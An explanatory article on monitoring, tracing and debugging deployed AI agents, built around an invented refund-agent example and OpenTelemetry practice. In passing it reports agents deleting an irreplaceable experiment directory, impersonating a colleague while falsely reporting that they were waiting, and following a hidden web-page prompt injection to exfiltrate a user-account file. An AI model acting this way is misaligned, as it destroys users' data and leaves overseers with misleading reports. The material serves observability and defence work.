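# Monitoring and debugging long-running AI applications in production

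## What makes a running AI application hard to watch

Monitoring an AI application means repeatedly measuring, while people use it, whether it still works as intended. Debugging it means finding out why it failed and fixing the cause. An AI application is a deployed product made up of a language model and the instructions, software and stored data that its operator has added around the model. Companies use these applications to answer customers, write software and process documents. Some are chatbots, and others are agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions through other software with little human direction. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) notes that coding agents can already work for hours on a single project. Many simpler applications stay in service for months.

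The standard way to monitor a web service is to check that its servers respond, count errors and time requests. These checks still matter for an AI application, whose servers can also fail. But they won't detect a wrong output that arrives promptly and without an error.

### One refund and the parts behind it

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that answers questions about deliveries, looks up orders and issues refunds. A customer writes that her new kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back. Her two recent orders are number 1041, the kettle, for $40, and number 1047, a coffee machine, for $140. The agent refunds the coffee machine and replies that the refund is on its way.

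The shop is invented, but its design is ordinary. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes a live deployment that lets shoppers at the cosmetics brands YSL Beauty and Kiehl's track orders and get answers. The mistake is also standard. In *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of how to operate agents, Wang, Pei and colleagues tested their methods on workflows that included a refund task with two order records. In some of the faulty runs, the agent picked the wrong order.

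The model in the shop's agent only takes in text and produces text. The shop, as the deployer, usually rents it from a model provider, a company that serves the model over the internet. The prompt is the standing instruction that the shop wrote, for example to refund damaged goods within 30 days. Tools are the functions through which the model's output has effects. One finds orders, one reads the refund policy, and one pays money back. The harness is the conventional software that connects these parts. It assembles the input for each model call, runs whichever tool the model's output names, and controls when the agent stops. The context is everything that goes into one call (the prompt, the conversation so far, and tool results). Memory is what the application stores for later, such as a note that a customer prefers store credit.

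Users are also part of the system, because what they write determines much of what it does. A session is one continuing exchange between a user and the application, made up of turns. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to finish.

The wrong refund could have come from almost any of these parts. The customer would see the same reply if the prompt did not cover customers with two orders, if the harness had cut the sentence that mentioned the kettle, or if the order tool had begun listing the newest purchase first.

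The harm an AI application can cause depends on what it can do. A conversational system can cause harm through what it says. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots that fill gaps with invented answers that sound like company policy, and courts, regulators and insurers that leave the business to pay. If the shop's agent wrongly promised a 90-day return period, someone could spot the error by checking the transcript against the policy.

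An autonomous system does harm through its actions, and the transcript may still look fine. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then finished the build. The benchmark scored the run as solved. The refund agent is a mixture of both kinds. Its reply to the customer is polite and strictly true, but the damage is in the payment records, and you can find it only by comparing the payment with what she asked for.

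### Three ways of running long

A customer who comes back to the same conversation all afternoon may fill the context window, which limits how much text a model can take in at once. Many harnesses then drop the oldest messages, and Wang, Pei and colleagues point out that these can include important instructions.

A run can have many steps that depend on one another, but the number of steps is a poor guide to the risk. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the damage came from the only two actions that changed anything outside the agent,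 the renaming and the misdirected message. A long run can also be a symptom of repeated failures, which can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty.

Finally, a service can be long-lived even when each run takes seconds, as with the refund agent. Over several months, the provider replaces the model, the shop rewrites its policy and a developer renames a database field. In one example from Wang, Pei and colleagues, a policy component supplies a field called "reason" where the refund service expects "refund reason code". The service rejects the request with an error, so the fault is easy to notice. A fault would be harder to notice if the shop shortened its return period but the agent's memory kept the old figure, because every request would still go through.

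### Monitoring, observability and their records

Monitoring means measuring things chosen in advance, such as refunds per hour or the share of requests that fail. Observability is how well recorded data can answer questions nobody thought of beforehand, such as why customers with two open orders complain more than others. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for such data, says developers of an observable application should be able to troubleshoot an issue without first adding more recording code. Debugging begins once somebody knows of a failure.

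The data comes in a few standard forms. A log is a timestamped message, such as "10:21:03, refund issued, order 1047". A metric is a number that summarises many events over a period, such as the average response time in the past hour. A span records one operation, with its name, start and end times, and details such as the order number. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one request or run, arranged to show which operations happened inside others.

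For agents, the OpenTelemetry conventions turn each agent invocation, model call and tool call into a span, as *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains, while durations and token counts become metrics. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers commonly charge by them.) *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) would also have the harness record every read and write of memory, and link each action to what led to it. A trace of the wrong refund, with invented timings, could look like this:

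| Span | Content | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | From the customer's request to the reply | 5.1 s | Success |
| Model call | Output: look up the customer's orders | 1.1 s | Success |
| Tool call | Result: 1041 (kettle, $40) and 1047 (coffee machine, $140) | 0.2 s | Success |
| Model call | Output: read the refund policy | 1.0 s | Success |
| Tool call | Result: refund damaged goods within 30 days | 0.1 s | Success |
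| Model call | Output: refund order 1047 | 1.3 s | Success |
| Tool call | Result: $140 paid | 0.4 s | Success |
| Model call | Output: "Your refund is on its way" | 0.9 s | Success |

### Why the health checks pass

Every status in that table is accurate. The refund tool received a real order number belonging to the right customer and paid the refund, but for the wrong order. A web service returns the code 200 when it has handled a request, and operators of cloud software conventionally treat a service that returns 200 as healthy. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that for an agent, the code is not evidence of correctness. Speed and cost don't reveal the mistake either, because they are the same whether the agent refunds the right order or the wrong one.

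Conventional software can fail this way too. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a shop that is up 100% of the time but sometimes fails to add black shoes to the cart when a customer clicks on them. A developer can write a rule for this and test it, because the click has one correct result. But the refund agent's correct action depends on a free-text message, and no field in the trace records that the customer meant the kettle.

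The same pattern occurs in tasks other than refunds. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to keep an appointment until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the appointment first and then finds no free slot, yet each call it makes can return a success code. In another of their examples, an expenses agent files a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and every span in the trace is complete. An error may also occur many steps before its visible effect. In an example from *Towards an Agent Operating System*, an outdated memory record that enters at step 3 can cause a failure that appears at step 18.

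Checking whether the agent finished its task is a better test, but it still misses many errors. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted agents just after an error and let them continue. In one test environment that simulates personal apps, 84 of the continuations passed the task's own success check. The original error, in some cases a duplicate payment, was still there in 40 of those.

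### The arithmetic of long runs

Suppose each step of a run succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, and one wrong step spoils the run. The chance that all *N* steps succeed is then *p*^*N*. If *p* is 99%, all seven steps of the refund run succeed about 93% of the time, so a shop that handles a thousand refunds a day would see nearly seventy spoiled runs daily. The chance that every step succeeds drops below one half at 69 steps and is about 13% at 200.

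Small gains in per-step accuracy make a long run much more likely to succeed. At 99.9% per step, the 200-step run succeeds about 82% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that the number of steps a model can complete with probability *s* is roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), so cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% makes the feasible run about ten times longer. They state two assumptions, neither of which holds in practice: accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and the model never corrects itself.

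Errors tend to lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers from a list, and most models got the first step right almost every time. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in the earlier conversation, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were also affected, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, largely were not. In real agent runs, Rahman and colleagues found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. This is weaker evidence than the planted errors, since a hard task may cause both mistakes.

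Success rates do not always fall as tasks get longer. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 episodes with ten models, in which average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones. The drop was steeper than the formula predicts, which the paper attributes to persistent errors. But average success on very long tasks was 52.1%, which is hard to reconcile with a risk that keeps rising. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, had suggested a constant risk per minute of the time a human would need, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. By 2026, Ord had concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

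*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success curves cannot show whether a run becomes safer as it continues. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half have a 10% risk. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, and the average risk among the surviving runs is about 2.2%, though no individual run has become safer. A deployer who wants to know where in a run failure is most likely needs records of the individual steps.

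Agents also recover from some of their errors, but the measured recovery rate depends heavily on how recovery is defined. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, counted individual errors. Agents corrected 54.8% of their errors in a set of mostly desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. They completed the task 60.0% of the time when they fixed all their errors, 20.6% when they fixed none and 18.0% when they fixed only some. Rahman and colleagues counted whole runs and found that agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake.

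Dokme and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the agent to undo the error, finish the task and, where there was a user, tell that user what had happened. The best of 12 models managed this in 16% of cases without help. Part of the shortfall is due to the errors themselves, since 15 of the 129 could not be fixed and the researchers could not establish whether another 57 could be. A shop should still care about this strict count, because an agent that notices its mistake after paying out $140 and doesn't mention it has not recovered in a way that is useful to the customer.

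A small mathematical model from Wang, Wen and colleagues shows how much recovery can matter. In it, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond rescue. The refund agent's run would be contaminated once the wrong order number was in its context, and beyond rescue once the money had gone. Suppose that at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, about 60% survive. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows why catching an error before it takes effect can be worth more than a modest gain in the AI model's accuracy.

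### The order of the work

Wang, Pei and colleagues divided the operation of agents into four stages (monitoring, detecting anomalies, locating the cause and resolving it) and tested what each adds. They ran 32 small tasks three times each, with deliberate faults in 72 of the 96 runs. Repairing runs after they ended raised the share with a correct final result from 25% to 99%, but half the runs had still done something unsafe along the way, such as modifying the wrong order. When a detector could interrupt the agent partway, 87.5% of runs were safe. Locating the faulty step shortened repairs but did not improve success by a statistically significant amount. The detector caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms, but it is unlikely to do as well on live traffic.

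All of this depends on the record of each run, so the deployer must first decide what to keep in it. The deployer then has to score the output, usually without a correct answer to compare it with, and track the scores over weeks for signs of decline. Scoring will miss some failures, so the deployer has to search for those separately. Once a failure is found, someone has to reproduce it, which is difficult when the same input can produce different output, then find the step that caused it, fix it and check the fix. The organisation must also decide whether one central team does this work or each team monitors its own agents, and it has to work within the limits of current tools. NIST, the US standards institute, has published a report on those limits.

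## Recording what the application did

A useful record of the wrong refund would contain the order number the model produced, the text it had read beforehand, and the order the payment service refunded. Instrumentation is the software that makes such a record. A deployer can put it in the application's code, at a gateway (a shared relay through which an organisation sends its model calls), or in the operating system of the machine that runs the application.

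### Three places to record

Recording inside the harness's code gives the fullest account, because the harness has access to nearly everything, including the memory it looked up, the prompt it chose, and the arguments it passed to each tool. But many developers build their harness on a ready-made framework, and somebody has to write recording code for each framework and update it when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial engineering work, and OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of it under review by engineers. In-code recording also misses activity outside the harness's code. If an agent runs a shell script, the harness records one tool call and its output, but not the other programs the script started.

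*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) adds structured logs to an agent without editing its code. Its Python package wraps the agent's public functions, so that each call writes an entry to an operational log when it starts and another when it finishes or fails. A cognitive log holds prompts, model outputs and any reasoning the model wrote out. A contextual log covers traffic with databases, web services and other outside systems, which the package captures by patching the standard Python libraries for them. All entries share a format with a timestamp, a trace identifier and a span identifier, so an engineer can combine the three logs. The package writes the operational and cognitive entries to a local file and can export everything to OpenTelemetry. If the export fails, the agent keeps running and the local file remains.

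The operational entries contain summaries, such as the number of arguments and the type of the result, which could be identical for orders 1041 and 1047. The package can also change what the application receives. When a model's output includes a marked section of reasoning, the package moves that section to the log and returns only the rest. If the harness would otherwise have included the reasoning in the next call, that call will lack it. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low but report no measurements.

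A gateway takes less work because one installation covers every team that sends its calls through it. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, written for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) says a gateway can record the model requested, the model that answered, the response time, the token counts and the outcome. Wang acknowledges that it misses planning, document retrieval and tool use inside the application, as well as any call that bypasses it.

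A gateway that stores message text also records tool results, because the harness sends each one back to the model in the next call. In the refund example, the gateway would have the list of orders and the output that named order 1047, but not the payment itself. If the payment service is slow, the harness might stop waiting and try again, and the customer could be paid twice, for a total of $280. The model would receive only one result, so the gateway's log would show one refund.

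Some providers now supply traces themselves. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic added a public beta of OpenTelemetry export for its API and managed agents in October. When an agent runs on the provider's machines, the deployer can't install software on them and depends on the data the provider exports.

A deployer that runs the application on its own machines can record what it does from the operating system. A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel that log these actions without changing the application. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF tool, which measures request rates, errors, response times and the dependencies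 between services. The tool can also add trace identifiers to logs that a service already writes, as OpenTelemetry's *Zero-code trace-log correlation with OBI* (2026) explains. Without these identifiers, an engineer has to guess from timestamps which log lines belong to a failed request.

### Matching model traffic to system events

A kernel log might show that a process read a file of user accounts, but not what led to it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) joins such logs to the agent's conversation with the model. Encryption hides that conversation on the network, so AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption library's functions to read the text before encryption and after decryption. A second set of probes records new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel discards events that don't come from the agent or from programs it started.

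The two streams have no common identifier, so AgentSight infers the links from three clues:

- **Process lineage.** A tree of which process started which connects a command to the agent, even when several other programs come between them.
- **Timing.** The tool associates a model response with events in a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after it.
- **Arguments.** A file name, web address or command in the response may reappear in a later request to the kernel.

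A second language model then reads the joined record and writes an assessment with a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues tried this on three cases. In the first, a coding agent had to download and build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the machine's file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server, as if that were part of the build. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the record a high attack score because the actions did not fit the task. In the second case, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, six coding agents worked on a shared project. The record, which had 3,153 events after merging, showed agents waiting for one another and retrying because of locked files.

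These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often it raises false alarms or misses attacks over a larger set of runs. Timing alone is a weak clue, because an action that the agent schedules for the next hour falls outside the window, and unrelated events on a busy machine may fall inside it. The second model could also be misled by the text it reads, which an attacker may have written.

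In tests with Claude Code, AgentSight increased running time by 2.9% on average. The increase was 3.4% for exploring a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling. Each comparison used three runs with AgentSight and three without. The largest difference was about four seconds in a task of roughly two minutes, and an agent's running time can vary by that much anyway. The results therefore suggest that the overhead is low, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

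This kind of recording would add little for the refund agent, because its few tools all pass through code the shop controls. It is more useful for agents that can run any command, such as the one that freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Records from several places are easier to combine if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI define such names. The main kinds of span come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*:

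| Span | Span name | Main attributes | Only if the deployer opts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent invocation | `invoke_agent` and the agent's name | Agent version, conversation identifier, model requested | Instructions and messages |
| Model call | `chat` and the model's name | Provider, model requested, model that answered, settings, token counts, reason for stopping | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
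| Tool call | `execute_tool` and the tool's name | Tool type, call identifier | Arguments and result |
| Retrieval | `retrieval` and the data source | Data source identifier | Search query and documents found |

The conventions require an operation name and a provider name on every model call, and an error type if the call failed. They also record the requested model separately from the one that responded, because a request for a general name such as "gpt-4" can go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". Newer additions include spans for planning, workflows and memory operations, according to Wang.

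The refund agent's run has this shape under the conventions, with invented names and the timings from before:

```
invoke_agent refund-agent        5.1 s   version 3.2, conversation c-8812
├── chat model-a                 1.1 s   stopped for a tool call
├── execute_tool find_orders     0.2 s
├── chat model-a                 1.0 s   stopped for a tool call
├── execute_tool read_policy     0.1 s
├── chat model-a                 1.3 s   stopped for a tool call
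├── execute_tool issue_refund    0.4 s
└── chat model-a                 0.9 s   finished
```

The order numbers do not appear in this tree. With the default settings, a refund for the kettle and a refund for the coffee machine produce the same record, apart from small differences in timing and token counts. A developer investigating the complaint would learn only that the agent issued a refund.

OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving the text out: storage is expensive, regulations may apply, and some people with access to operational data may not be allowed to read customers' messages. It says deployers can record no content, record it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. It considers recording content on spans suitable for settings such as test environments, and recommends external storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data.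 It has not yet settled on a common way to write the reference, and its documentation still lists this as a "TODO".

The shop can instead add its own attribute to the refund span, containing only the order number and the amount. This would show which order the agent refunded without storing any of the conversation, but it would not show why the agent chose that order.

Two details of the conventions affect the numbers on a dashboard. Holloran (2026) points out in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that a model-call span should include automatic retries. If it covers only the final attempt, a call that the provider first refused looks fast even though the user waited for both attempts. Providers also count input tokens differently. When a call repeats text from an earlier one, the provider can reuse stored work for that text and charge less for it. OpenAI's input count includes these cached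 tokens, while Anthropic reports them separately. For a call with 40,000 input tokens, 36,000 of them cached, OpenAI's input count would be 40,000 and Anthropic's would be 4,000. The conventions specify the total, so the recording code has to add Anthropic's figures together before storing the count.

The conventions still have "Development" status, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, so names can still change. Version 1.37 replaced the separate event for every message with three combined fields because the events were hard to query in long conversations, according to the database company Greptime (2026). Additions in versions 1.38 to 1.40 included evaluation results, retrieval spans and counts of cached tokens. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the conventions out of its main collection with version 1.42.0, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now directs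 readers to a separate repository. Wang found no official release there on August 21, and Holloran found everything there still marked Development on December 4.

Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, existing instrumentation based on version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old names until the user opts in to new ones, so two libraries in one application can describe the same call differently. For example, the name of one attribute for cached tokens contains "cache_creation" in the documentation from before the move and "cache_write" in Holloran's code. A dashboard that looks for one name will not show data recorded under the other. Deployers should pin the version of each recording library and test their dashboards before upgrading.

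### What a later replay needs

A trace can show what happened during a run without containing enough information to replay it. Replaying a run means executing it again with some of its original inputs held fixed, which is possible only if the deployer saved those inputs at the time.

| What to save | Why it may be unavailable later |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, as reported in the response | The provider can move a model name to a newer version |
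| Versions of the prompt, tool definitions and harness | The shop edits all of them |
| Settings, such as temperature (which controls randomness), token limit and seed | Defaults change, and the harness may choose settings for each call |
| Full tool results | The same lookup today would show order 1047 as already refunded |
| Memory that the agent read | A later run may have overwritten it |
| Active experiments | Some customers may have received a different prompt or tool |
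| Session age, in turns and in time | An old session may have lost its first messages |

A seed is a number that a model service can use to make its random choices repeatable. OpenTelemetry's conventions describe it only as making the same result "more likely", so the deployer should save the model's outputs as well. The conversation identifier can be used to work out a session's age, but only while the first turn is still in storage. Recording the turn number and the session's start time on every run avoids that problem. OpenTelemetry's model-call attributes have no dedicated field for experiments, so the deployer needs a custom one.

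The record should also contain the input exactly as the harness sent it. Suppose the harness had cut the sentence about the kettle to save space. The chat history in the shop's database would still include that sentence, so an engineer who replayed the run from that history would probably see the agent refund the right order and fail to reproduce the fault.

### The cost of keeping everything

Saving the input of every call takes a lot of space, because each call repeats most of the one before it. Take an agent that makes 60 model calls per run, with an average context of 40,000 tokens and about 4 bytes per token:

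60 × 40,000 × 4 bytes = 9.6 MB per run

At 10,000 runs a day, this comes to 96 GB a day. Nearly all of it is duplication. If the context grows evenly from almost nothing to 80,000 tokens, the average is still 40,000, but the last call contains everything that came before. Storing each message once takes

80,000 × 4 bytes = 0.32 MB per run

or about 3.2 GB a day, a thirtieth as much. More generally, a run of *N* calls with an evenly growing context takes about *N*/2 times as much space in full copies as in single ones, so the saving is greatest for long runs.

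The calculation assumes that the harness only adds messages. If the harness also drops messages or replaces them with a summary, the record has to include the summaries and list which messages each call contained, or nobody can rebuild the input later. The prompt and the tool definitions need only one copy per version, since every run shares them. Images and audio can be far larger than the text and need a separate estimate.

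Storing each message once in external storage works well because several spans can refer to the same copy. Putting the full text on every span takes more storage and can fail, because many tracing systems limit the size of an attribute. A system that cuts off the end of a long input may remove the latest tool result, which is often the part an engineer needs.

### Choosing which runs to keep

Many deployers reduce the volume of trace data by sampling, which means keeping the traces of only some runs. They can decide whether to keep a run's trace when the run starts or after it ends.

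With sampling at the start, the system decides at random whether to keep a run, say with a 1% chance, and every later span follows that decision. Runs that aren't kept need no trace storage. The decision can use only what is known at that moment, so OpenTelemetry recommends that recording code set the operation, provider, requested model and server address as soon as it creates a model-call span. A deployer could use these to keep a larger share of the calls to a new model.

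Random sampling represents ordinary runs well but misses most of the rare ones. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 10,000 daily runs refunds the wrong order. That makes ten wrong refunds a day, and a 1% sample keeps one every ten days on average. The chance that the sample misses all 70 in a week is 0.99^70, or about 49%.

Sampling after a run ends lets the system check the whole run before keeping or discarding it. A typical rule keeps every run that had an error or was unusually slow or expensive, plus 1% of the rest. This saves nearly all the crashes and timeouts, but the system must hold every span until the run is over. If runs last eight hours and start evenly through the day, a third of the day's runs are in progress at any time. A run that pauses for a customer's reply may have no clear end, so the system also needs a time limit after which it keeps or discards the run anyway.

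Such a rule doesn't help catch the wrong refund. The refund had no error, took 5.1 seconds and cost the usual amount, so it falls into "the rest" and still has a 1% chance of being kept. Sampling after a trace is complete can select only for signs of failure that somebody has already written into a rule. The customer may not notice the mistake until her card statement arrives two weeks later, and by then the shop has probably deleted the trace.

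The shop can avoid this by keeping every run for as long as complaints usually take to arrive, then keeping only a sample. If it stores each message once, 30 days of complete records take 96 GB, the same as one day of full copies. It could also keep a small permanent record of every action that moves money, since customers are most likely to dispute those.

If each turn of a conversation is a separate trace and the system keeps 10% of traces at random, the chance of keeping all of a five-turn conversation is one in 100,000. If the system samples by conversation identifier instead, it keeps or drops each conversation as a whole. The deployer also has to record the sampling rate for each group of runs. Otherwise, a collection that contains every crash and 1% of the successes would make the application look far worse than it is.

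OpenTelemetry allows message content to bypass sampling. A library that supports uploading content to external storage should call the upload function whether or not the system keeps the span. The upload then needs to include the trace identifier, because a reference to the content written on the span is lost if the span is discarded.

### Private data in the record

Customers tell a support agent things that an ordinary server log would not contain, such as home addresses, health problems or the reason for returning a gift. Holloran warns that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. Copying conversations into traces can therefore let more people read what customers said.

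A deployer has to check each recording tool separately, because turning off content recording in one doesn't turn it off in the others. AgentSight reads the decrypted traffic directly, so it captures messages even if the application's own instrumentation leaves them out. AlSayyad and colleagues include web request headers in their contextual log, and these headers often contain keys that give access to other services.

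Redaction means removing or replacing sensitive text. It can happen in the application, before any data leaves the process, or in a collector, a separate program that receives traces from many applications and forwards them. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) includes redaction among the collector's tasks before export. Redacting in the collector lets one set of rules cover every application, but the unredacted text still has to travel to the collector. Redacting inside the application avoids that, but developers then have to maintain the rules in each one.

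Pattern matching works for data with a fixed form, such as card numbers, but it will miss the personal details in a sentence like "I need the inhaler before my son's school trip". It can also remove details needed for debugging. For example, if a rule replaces every order number with "ORDER", the log no longer shows which of a customer's two orders the agent refunded. A better rule gives each value its own substitute and uses it consistently, so that 1041 becomes "order A" and 1047 becomes "order B". The log then still shows whether the agent refunded the wrong order, and the table linking the substitutes to the real numbers can be stored under tighter access.

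External storage makes it easier to give people different levels of access. Most engineers need only the timings, token counts and errors, so the shop can open the text of a conversation to a few people working on a particular complaint and log who reads what. Gateways may offer a similar split. Wang describes a TrueFoundry setting that strips inputs and outputs from exported spans but keeps the token counts, response times and model details.

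Wang also notes that the conventions leave the retention period to the operator. A single period rarely suits every kind of record. Daily totals contain little personal data and are useful for years, because a slow decline is only visible when compared with old figures. Message text is the most sensitive part, and it becomes less useful once customers have stopped complaining about a given week. A shop might keep totals for two years, span trees for six months and text for 30 days, with an exception for failures still under investigation. Some deployers also have a legal duty to keep logs for a minimum time. Deletion also has to cover copies, including backups, the tracing vendor's storage and any conversations that a developer has saved as test cases.

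Contracts can rule out retention altogether, and what the deployer may keep depends on who made the promise. If the model provider has agreed not to store the deployer's prompts and outputs, the deployer may still keep its own copy. That copy matters more than usual, because the provider can't look up the call afterwards. If instead the deployer has promised a business customer not to store any messages, it has to delete the text when the request ends.

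The deployer can then store the span tree without content, if the contract permits that. It can also write the text to storage that the customer owns and ask for access when something goes wrong. A third option is to check each run while the text is still in memory and save only the result, such as whether the refunded item matches the one the customer named. Saving a hash (a short code computed from the text) instead of the text can still reveal an order number, because anyone with the hash can compute the hashes of all possible order numbers and find the match. Checks made during the run protect the text better, but the deployer has to choose them in advance and will have no text from old runs to search if a new kind of complaint arrives.

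## Scoring live output when no correct answer is known

Once the shop has records of its runs, it has to work out which ones went wrong. Before release, a developer can write the correct answer next to each test question, but nobody has written one for a live customer's message about a broken kettle. The shop can instead judge the output using fixed rules, later events, customers' opinions, its own staff or another language model.

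| Method | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Which sessions it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A refund larger than the order's price, or two refunds for one order | A permitted refund for the wrong order | All |
| Later outcomes | A reopened ticket, or a refund that staff reverse | Errors that nobody notices or has a reason to report | Those old enough for the outcome to have arrived |
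| Ratings and complaints | Confusing, rude or useless replies | Errors that customers can't see, or that please them | Those whose customers choose to respond |
| Human review | Anything a reviewer can check against the records | Rare failures, because the sample is small | Those the shop selects |
| Model judge | Faults that its instructions describe and its input reveals | Faults outside either of these | All, if the shop pays for it |

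The methods in the table go from least to most expensive, except for the model judge. It costs less per session than human review but comes later because the shop needs people's verdicts to find out how often the judge is wrong.

### Rules and later outcomes

A rule is a few lines of code that can check every session at almost no cost. In a refund example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and resolved the ticket, while a language model grades empathy and clarity. The $100 limit would have flagged the $140 refund for the coffee machine, but only by luck. If the customer's other order had been a $35 toaster, refunding it by mistake would have passed every coded check.

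A stricter rule could compare the product in the customer's message with the product refunded. This fails if she writes "the thing that came on Friday" instead of "kettle". Rules that require particular wording also reject correct work. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents and compared the labels with the results of the benchmarks' own rules. The rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts had labelled successful. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that put the name in a full sentence. The safest rules for live traffic are conditions that every correct run must meet, such as never refunding more than the customer paid.

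Later outcomes also take little work to collect, because the shop's other systems already record them. The shop only has to link each reopened ticket or reversed refund to the original session. The main drawback is delay. If half of all reversals take more than two weeks, last week's sessions will look better than they are, so the shop should compare groups of sessions at the same age.

Outcomes are also biased towards errors that give customers a reason to come back. A customer who receives $140 for a $40 kettle has little reason to write again, but one who receives $40 for a $140 coffee machine probably will. Complaints would therefore make errors against customers look more common than errors in their favour, even if the agent made both equally often.

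### What users report

Most users never rate anything. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant used inside Google between March and May 2025. The 372 developers in the sample rated something in 2% of their roughly 6,300 conversations. The researchers also had a language model classify the tone of the developers' follow-up messages. This gave a positive or negative signal for about 8% of turns, compared with 0.6% for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The model's labels matched human readers' labels in 75% of the cases checked.

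A feedback button attracts satisfied and dissatisfied users more than neutral ones, and asking for feedback introduces a different bias, according to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025). Suppose 1% of the shop's sessions are bad, and customers rate 20% of the bad sessions but only 2% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 sessions, the shop gets 20 ratings from bad sessions and 198 from good ones. Even if every rating is accurate, about 9% will be negative, nine times the true share of bad sessions.

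A deployer can try to correct for this by estimating how likely different groups are to respond. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) does so by topic and tests the method on simulated feedback. At one setting of the bias, its intervals contained the true value in all 50 trials. Versions that started with weak assumptions about who responds missed by 22 to 33 percentage points. The shop would therefore need evidence, separate from the ratings, about the customers who don't respond.

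The kind of feedback also affects the result. In October 2024, 75.7% of users' thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude were positive, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026). In the Google study, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The products differ, but part of the gap probably exists because people who need a correction have to write another message, while satisfied people can stop.

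High ratings don't show that the output was good, either. *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations that could undermine users' judgement received more thumbs-up than the baseline. Conversely, *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) found that many satisfied users leave negative comments. The shop should read complaints for examples of what goes wrong, but it can't use them to estimate how often problems occur.

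### Human review in practice

A reviewer can open the payment record and see that order 1047 was the coffee machine. If the shop picks sessions at random, the reviewers' findings represent the whole service. But random review finds few rare failures, just as random sampling of traces keeps few of them. Reviewers also disagree. When Lù and colleagues had a second expert label some of their runs, the two experts agreed on whether the run had succeeded in 89.3% of cases.

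*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how companies do this. Its data come from interviews and a survey conducted between April and November 2025. The interviews covered 20 teams, 14 with an agent in full production and six with one in a final pilot. The survey ran from July 28 to October 29 and received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about agents in production or pilot use.

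Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation methods in a survey by Pan and colleagues, 23 (74%) reported using human review, 52% a model judge and 42% rules. Respondents could choose more than one method, so the result does not support the paper's statement that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation.

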